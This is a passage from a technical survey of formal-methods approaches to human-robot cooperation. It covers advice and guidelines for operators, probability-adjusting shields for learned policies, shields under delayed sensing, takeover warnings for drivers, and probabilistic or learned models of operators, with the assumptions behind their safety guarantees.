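| 2 or more onions | 2 or fewer onions | The human always succeeded; the robot succeeded in over 70% of cases even at high thresholds |

In the last setting, a soup with exactly two onions suits both. With a low threshold, and so more requests, the share of cases in which both succeeded rose to as high as 95%.

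The middle row shows that two agents with conflicting recipes can take turns when the task continues forever. If the task were to make a single soup, only one of them could have its recipe made. The even split at 0.07 depends on how the simulated human behaves, so it isn't a recommendation for real kitchens.

### Advice for tasks that end

Schuppe and colleagues study tasks with an end, such as delivering an object, and express them in a version of LTL for finite sequences of events. A person can still stall such a task forever, so the robot may need cooperation for these tasks too.

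Schuppe and colleagues use PRISM-games to look for a robot strategy that completes the task. If the robot needs the person's cooperation, its advice is the weakest set of assumptions about the person that is sufficient to complete the task.

Schuppe explains in his thesis that this approach avoids an explicit model of the person because human behaviour depends on context and preferences that are hard to describe.

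In the online user study, participants rated advice based on weaker assumptions higher than advice based on stronger ones, and they committed fewer violations with it than with no communication. These findings support giving advice and keeping it sparse, but they do not establish that weaker assumptions prevent more violations than stronger ones.

Gitelson and colleagues argue that this robot would give unnecessary advice even to a person with the same task, because it follows a strategy fixed in advance. They did not test this. A fair comparison would have required changing their tasks to ones that end, and they considered endless tasks essential to their method. For a one-time delivery, the older approach may be the more natural choice, since the robot has little opportunity to try different ways of cooperating.

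### A shield that enforces progress

Templates can also help a shield to enforce progress. Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the STARs*, developed such a shield for programs that have learned to choose actions with certain probabilities. The shield adjusts these probabilities at every step:

- An unsafe action gets probability 0.
- A co-live action loses γ · c, where c is the number of times the program has already taken it.
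- An action in a live group gains γ · c, where c is the number of missed opportunities since the program last took an action from that group.

The *enforcement parameter* γ controls how quickly the shield pushes the program toward making progress. After each adjustment, the shield rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. It then removes actions whose probability is at or below a small threshold θ and rescales again. Without θ, an unwanted action could keep a tiny probability forever, and the program might by bad luck never make progress.

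Suppose a learned program lays out the bench instead of the worker. It leaves a narrow gap with probability 0.9 and opens the bench with probability 0.1, and the arm needs an open bench again and again. With θ = 0.05, the probability of an open bench develops like this:

| Narrow layouts in a row | Open bench with γ = 0.1 | Open bench with γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 18% | 55% |
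| 5 | 40% | 85% |
| 10 | 55% | 92% |
| 17 | 67% | 100% |
| 170 | 100% | 100% |

After an open layout, the count resets to zero and the program returns to its earlier behavior. The count for a co-live action never resets, so the shield eventually blocks that action permanently.

This shield allows γ to change during operation, whereas the weight λ in the shields of Avni and colleagues is fixed when the shield is computed. A designer could raise γ after an alarm, when a robot must reach a safe zone quickly, and lower it afterwards. The shield can also handle additional goals or a broken actuator without retraining the program.

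Anand and colleagues tested it in three simulated settings. In one, a grid world, a robot collected rewards but also had to keep returning to a particular region. Across 383 grids, a higher γ led to more visits to the region and lower rewards, especially when the region was far from the rewards. Making the robot's choices more random led to similar rewards but far fewer visits. For versions of Overcooked-AI with between 68,000 and 2.2 million states, the computation took up to about an hour, all before operation began.

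In the remaining setting, a simulated lunar lander had learned to land safely, but not necessarily on the helipad. The researchers placed the helipad at random and compared three versions over 200 landings:

| Version | Landed on the helipad | Average steps to land there |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 10.5% | 5,868 |
| Safety shield | 31% | 8,082 |
| Shield with a liveness condition | 87% | 4,650 |

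The safety shield was only meant to keep the lander inside the area and prevent it from landing outside the helipad. The liveness shield, which steered the lander towards the helipad, worked much better. No proof of correctness supports these figures, because the shield used a simple grid of positions and ignored the lander's speed and tilt. The liveness shield's result also depends on a well-chosen γ.

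Such a shield cannot be applied directly to a person because it needs the probability of each possible action, and a worker, unlike a learned program, cannot supply those probabilities.

### Different meanings of "minimal"

All these methods aim to interfere as little as possible, but they measure interference differently:

| Method | What it keeps small |
|---|---|
| Guidelines of Tumova and Dimarogonas | The worst-case average number of forbidden inputs per operator turn |
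| Fairness assumptions of Chatterjee and colleagues | The list of fair moves, until no move can be dropped |
| Advice of Schuppe and colleagues | The strength of the assumptions about the person |
| Requests of Gitelson and colleagues | The useful behaviour that the template excludes (none), and the requests made while lapses are rare |
| Shield of Anand and colleagues | The change to the program's action probabilities |

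Anand and colleagues prove that, with suitable values of γ and θ, the shield reduces the probability of any beginning of a play that could still lead to success by at most an arbitrarily small amount. They also prove that if the template contains only live groups, the shield can make the average change to the probabilities arbitrarily small. Both results are possible because a liveness condition doesn't specify how often progress must occur. A shield that changes the probabilities very little satisfies the condition, but the wanted event may then be extremely rare. A designer who needs ten large parts a day has to account for that rate when choosing γ.

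The measures can also contradict each other. For the large parts, a template with the hard advice and a live group for "open" permits narrow gaps in almost every round, so its level of limitation is 2. Forbidding the narrow layout altogether lowers the level to 1, although this excludes many plays in which the arm assembles large parts forever. The level counts only forbidden inputs, so the request to open the bench from time to time does not affect it.

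## What the guarantees assume about the operator and the model

A guideline's safety proof for the arena applies to the real workshop only if the arm and the worker take turns, the arena includes everything dangerous that can happen, both sides know the current state without delay, and the worker follows all hard advice. A shield that changes commands needs all of these conditions except the last.

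### Taking turns

The "pass" input of Tumova and Dimarogonas covers moments when one player has nothing to do, but it does not help when both players act at once. Suppose a mobile robot and the worker can both enter a narrow aisle beside the bench. In the arena, one enters first and the other sees that the aisle is taken, but in reality both may see a free aisle and enter at the same time.

A modeller can represent this by letting the robot move first while the worker cannot yet see its choice. The advice to the worker must then be the same whether or not the robot has entered, so one of the two must always stay out.

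Speed causes a similar problem. A worker may make two movements during one swing of the arm, and the modeller has to foresee this and add states in between. *Timed games* avoid this workaround because each player picks an action and a waiting time, and the player with the shorter wait acts first.

### A finite model that leaves nothing out

A guideline can forbid only the inputs that the modeller has listed. If the model omits a second worker who sometimes reaches across from the other side of the bench, the guideline is still correct for the model, but it doesn't account for that worker. An omission does the most harm where the model looks safest, because the best strategy goes there most often. The arena contains no dangerous input at H2far, so the best strategy sends the arm to the far end in every round and would expose it to any forgotten danger there each time.

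A finite model also has to round. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) models two cars approaching a crossing, with distances in steps of 2 metres, speeds in steps of 1 metre per second and time in steps of half a second. This gives about 1.1 million combinations of positions and speeds. A car moving at 1 metre per second covers only a quarter of a distance step per time step, so rounding to the nearest value would keep it still forever in the model. To stay on the safe side, the researchers overestimated acceleration and underestimated braking power.

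Even so, rounding errors occasionally took their simulated car into states where the shield had no safe action left. No violation followed, but the proof no longer applied at those moments. In his thesis, Cano Córdoba lists as a basic limitation that the shield's behaviour is undefined when reality differs from the model. He also notes that a cautious model has to be tuned by hand for each application.

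Splitting a model into parts can also weaken the guarantee. For a self-parking car, Cano Córdoba computed a separate shield for each nearby pedestrian and allowed only the actions that all the shields accepted. One shield might require the car to brake and another require it to accelerate, leaving no permitted action. He did not encounter such a case, since hard braking is usually safe at parking speed.

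### Knowing the state too late

Measuring, sending and processing data take time, so a shield's sensor data is out of date when it arrives. Cano Córdoba and colleagues assume that the delay is at most δ steps. The shield then has the state from δ steps ago and the actions its own machine has chosen since, but not what anyone else has done in that time. Several current states may fit this information. An action counts as safe only if it is safe in all of them, given that later decisions will also rely on delayed information.

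Listing every combination of old state and pending actions would make the game grow exponentially with the delay δ. The researchers therefore solve the game without delay first, then for a delay of one step, then two, and so on. A state that is lost with a short delay is also lost with a longer one, so the program can delete it before solving for the next delay.

When an unsafe action has several safe replacements, the shield compares the states they may lead to. It can score a state by its *robustness*, the number of steps to the nearest unsafe state, or its *controllability*, the longest delay at which the state would still be safe. Because the current state is unknown, the shield averages the score over all possible states. Cano Córdoba proves in his thesis that the two scores can differ by any amount, but in the experiments they usually led to the same correction.

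In one experiment, a robot collected treasures in a grid world while a child chased it, and the shield had to prevent collisions. The treasure and intervention figures below are averages over 100 runs of 2,000 steps. The post-shield is the version that maximizes robustness. The last row comes from the crossing with two cars, where each step of delay is half a second.

| Delay in steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
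|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasures with a post-shield | 42.5 | 34.3 | 31.5 | 26.8 |
| Interventions by the post-shield | 90.9 | 107.5 | 114.1 | 122.0 |
| Treasures with a pre-shield | 50.1 | 36.0 | 34.6 | 30.2 |
| Interventions by the pre-shield | 117.4 | 150.4 | 160.1 | 182.2 |
| Time to compute the shield for two cars | 1.5 s | 13 s | 48 s | 167 s |

With a delay of three steps, the robot with the post-shield collected over a third fewer treasures because it had to keep further away from where it had last seen the child.

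In the driving simulator CARLA, the shields prevented collisions in every situation tested, but they braked earlier as the delay grew. A simulated pedestrian could move 1 metre per step, so with a three-step delay the shield had to assume that someone last seen 8 metres away could be only 5 metres away. In the experiment with two cars, the shields switched on and off several times during a single approach because they guarded against worst-case movements of the other car that often did not happen.

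A guideline can also fail if it is shown late. If the workshop's display is one operator turn behind, a worker at H1 still sees the advice for H0, which warns against blocking the path but not against reaching under the gripper. A safe display would need to show the prohibitions for every state the play may have reached, so some of its warnings could be unnecessary.

### Following hard advice every time

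Suppose the worker chooses a forbidden input with probability q on each turn with hard advice, independently of earlier turns. A worker who always opens the bench gets hard advice once per round, at H0, provided the arm uses the far end. A worker who always leaves a narrow gap gets it twice per round, at H0 and H1.

| Value of q | No accident in 1,000 rounds, always open | No accident in 1,000 rounds, always narrow |
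|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 14% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 82% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 98% |

Soft advice against the narrow layout therefore halves the number of occasions on which a lapse would cause an accident. The level of limitation does not measure this benefit because it counts forbidden inputs. Three prohibitions on every third turn count the same as one prohibition on every turn, although the worker has three times as many occasions for a lapse in the second case.

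To estimate q, a designer would need to know how often, over weeks of routine work, people choose an action that a machine has warned them against. The user study by Schuppe and colleagues suggests that advice reduces violations, but it was an online experiment.

A short trial with fresh participants can overestimate how well people respond later in a shift. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators* (Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues, 2015) cites a 1990 report by Makeig and colleagues on tasks in which people watch for simple, infrequent signals. Response rates began to fall after as little as three minutes and eventually levelled off at 70–80% of their initial value. These figures do not carry over directly to the workshop, where advice appears in every round.

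Wang, Humphrey and colleagues (2017), in *Trust-based Multi-Robot Symbolic Motion Planning with a Human-in-the-Loop*, write that people who do not trust a robot are likely to ignore its help and do the task themselves. Their system estimates a supervisor's trust in each robot while the robots work, based on the robot's performance, the supervisor's performance, faults and the supervisor's interventions. It assigns more destinations to the robots the supervisor trusts more.

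No replacement guideline can drop hard advice, so if q is too high, the designer has to change the task or deal with the operator's behaviour another way, such as by describing it in the model.

### Calling the driver in time

The simplest way to describe a person is by their reaction time. *Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems* (Li, Sadigh and colleagues, 2014) uses a reaction time to design a car that drives itself most of the time and asks the driver to take over when necessary. Unlike in the workshop, the danger here comes from other traffic, and the person is the fallback.

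The method starts from a specification that no controller can satisfy on its own and a number T, the steps the driver needs to respond. It then proceeds as follows:

1. The program computes a counterstrategy with which the surroundings can force a failure, and draws it as a graph.
2. It marks the failures. Some are states where the car has no legal move left. Others are loops in which the surroundings can trap the car so that it never fulfils a liveness condition.
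3. It removes every state less than T steps away from a failure, because a warning there would come too late.
4. It gives each remaining move of the surroundings a weight and finds the cheapest set of moves that separates the start from all failures. This is a *minimum cut*, a standard problem with fast algorithms.
5. It computes a controller that is correct as long as none of these moves occurs, and a monitor that alerts the driver as soon as one does.

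A move straight into a failure has weight 1. The weight of any other move is

penalty × (steps to the nearest failure) / (number of moves open to the surroundings)

where the designer sets the penalty for each state. The division reflects the assumption that the surroundings pick their moves at random. The number of steps accounts for the driver's effort, since a driver who takes over far from any failure has to drive for longer.

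Li and colleagues prove that the driver gets at least T steps of warning and that the controller works correctly until the warning and for T − 1 steps after it. The result requires every failure to be at least T steps from the start. The proof does not cover what the driver does after taking over. They also leave the question of when to hand control back for future work, though they suggest that the system could signal when it has reached a state it can handle again.

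In Li and colleagues' example, a car must follow another car and keep it in sight while a third car may cut in between them. With T = 1, the program found three moves that should trigger a warning. All three start from the initial position, and in each the third car moves up in the other lane. The example involved no human drivers, but Li and colleagues cite driver reaction times of 1 to 2.5 seconds, so with half-second steps T would have to be between 2 and 5. A larger T means earlier warnings, many of them about dangers that never occur.

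Li and colleagues consider systems that override the driver unsafe because a complete model of the surroundings is hard to build. But their own method depends on the same kind of model to determine when to warn the driver. If the model omits a danger, the driver gets no warning of it.

### An operator made of probabilities

Feng and colleagues go further and describe the operator's mistakes and preferences with probabilities. Their 2015 conference paper has a journal version, *Synthesis of Human-in-the-Loop Control Protocols for Autonomous Systems* (Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues, 2016). In their example, a drone surveys a network of roads with six waypoints. It mostly steers itself, while the operator points the camera, decides whether the drone should loop again for a better picture, and picks the next road at three of the waypoints.

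The operator model contains these parts:

- *Workload* is low or high, each with probability one half.
- *Accuracy* is the probability of getting a good picture, and it is lower under high workload.
- *Fatigue* multiplies the accuracy by a factor f below 1 after a certain number of pictures.
- *Road choices* follow fixed probabilities at each of the three waypoints.

Combining this with the drone's own 63 states gives a model with about 60,000 states. The program PRISM then computes the flight plan with the lowest expected time or fuel use. The guarantee applies to the average over many missions, and only if the model's probabilities are right.

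The best plan can differ from one operator to the next. For visiting three waypoints, it used 8 units of fuel with a cautious operator who always avoids the restricted zones, and 5 units with an operator who tends to fly through them. The second plan crossed one restricted zone. The program can also calculate how much longer a safer plan takes. With one set of values, the fastest plan took about 400 time units and entered a restricted zone 0.75 times on average, while avoiding the zones altogether took at least 1,040 time units.

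Feng and colleagues also computed plans without assigning probabilities to the operator's road choices. They treated the operator as an opponent who might pick the worst road every time, but still modeled picture quality as random. The expected time to visit the three waypoints rose to around 3,500 units. To make this worst case less severe, they introduced a *delegation probability*, the chance that the operator leaves the choice of road to the drone. Using it requires fewer assumptions than a full set of road probabilities, and designers could measure it during training. The drone finished faster when the operator delegated more often.

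All of these results come from invented numbers, which the researchers chose to fit general trends in human factors research because they had no data from real operators. The results therefore illustrate what the method can compute but don't show how a real operator would affect a mission.

*Synthesis of Shared Control Protocols with Provable Safety and Performance Guarantees* (Jansen, Cubuktepe and Topcu, 2016) applies a similar idea to a robot that blends simultaneous commands from a person and a program. Its model of the person's commands includes randomness from causes such as fatigue or a poor understanding of the problem.

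### Learning the driver model

A designer can have a program learn how a person behaves instead of choosing the probabilities by hand. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, published in November 2025, does this for a driver who follows another car on a single-lane road. The driver is simulated with ACT-R, a psychological theory of perception, memory and decision-making written as a program.

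A learning algorithm feeds this simulated driver sequences of inputs and records the reactions. Each input is the time gap to the car ahead, rounded to one of four levels. Each output is the chosen acceleration together with the mental steps that led to it. The algorithm then builds a small state machine that reacts in the same way, tests it against the simulation with random input sequences, and corrects it wherever the two differ. The finished model has 13 states and 52 transitions, one for each combination of state and input level.

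This model then becomes one of the players in a timed game, along with the two cars, sensor errors and the controller. The controller's options make up the level of automation:

| Mode | When | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | No hazard | Leaves the driver's acceleration unchanged |
| Advisory | Low risk | Prompts the driver to check the gap again |
| Intervention | High risk | Overrides the driver and brakes |

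The program UPPAAL computes a strategy for switching between these modes. If no strategy is safe, the designer can give the controller more options or refine the driver model, then try again. On a single lane, passing the car ahead would mean a collision, and the strategy guarantees that this never happens before the car reaches its destination. The guarantee holds only for drivers who behave like the learned model.

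The researchers tested the strategy in simulation and reported that it kept a safe distance. A printed excerpt does not quite match the table of modes. In two of the excerpt's three rows that are purely in nominal mode, the car accelerates although the driver model had chosen to brake or hold its speed. The columns for the driver's choice and the car's action may record different moments, but the paper does not explain the mismatch.

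This result is not yet a guarantee about real drivers. The learned model always reacts the same way to the same history, but people do not. Random tests can miss differences between the learned model and the ACT-R driver, and the planned loop that would feed failures back into the learning has not yet run. The ACT-R driver may also differ from a human driver. The game assumes that the controller knows the driver's state of mind exactly, but in a real car the controller would have to infer it from weak signals such as gaze and facial expression.

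### Worst case or model of the person

Worst-case guidelines need no data about how the operator behaves. Their guarantees hold for a tired worker, a new one or one with unusual habits, as long as the worker follows the hard advice. The guarantees don't depend on the operator's preferences, but they do require the arena to list correctly what the operator is able to do.

Guarantees that allow for worst-case behavior make systems more cautious. Feng and colleagues' drone needed many times longer when the operator might always choose the worst road, and the delayed shields at the crossing often guarded against movements that the other car never made. Cano Córdoba warns that excessive caution can erode users' trust. If Wang and colleagues are right that people ignore help from a robot they don't trust, too many warnings could make operators less likely to follow a guideline, and the guideline's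 proof depends on their following it.

With a model of the operator, a designer can leave out advice against actions the operator would never take. But data on rare actions are scarce, and in safety problems these are often the actions that matter. Suppose a designer watches a worker for 1,000 rounds, never sees them block a path, and so drops the advice against blocking. At the usual 95% confidence level, the worker could still block a path as often as once in about 330 rounds. At that rate, the worker has a 95% chance of blocking a path at least once in the next 1,000 rounds.

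The 2025 work uses active learning partly because a learner that chooses its own inputs can look for rare reactions missing from ordinary records. It can do this freely with a simulated driver, but not with a real one, because the search could involve provoking near-collisions.

Feng and colleagues let the designer specify a range of probabilities for the operator's choices at a waypoint, rather than a single set. They call this range an *admissible operating region*. A region with a single point is a fully specified model of the person, and a region with every possible set of probabilities is the worst case. A larger region covers more kinds of operator but worsens the plan's guaranteed performance. The program can show which corner of the region limits performance most, so the designer can collect data on that behaviour first.

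In the workshop, the designer could also derive the hard advice from the worst case and use observations of the worker only to choose the soft advice. If the worker leaves a narrow gap in fewer than a third of the rounds, dropping the soft advice reduces the average number of prohibitions. If the estimate of how often the worker does this is wrong, the worker sees more warnings than necessary and has more chances to lapse, but the safety proof still holds for anyone who follows the hard advice.
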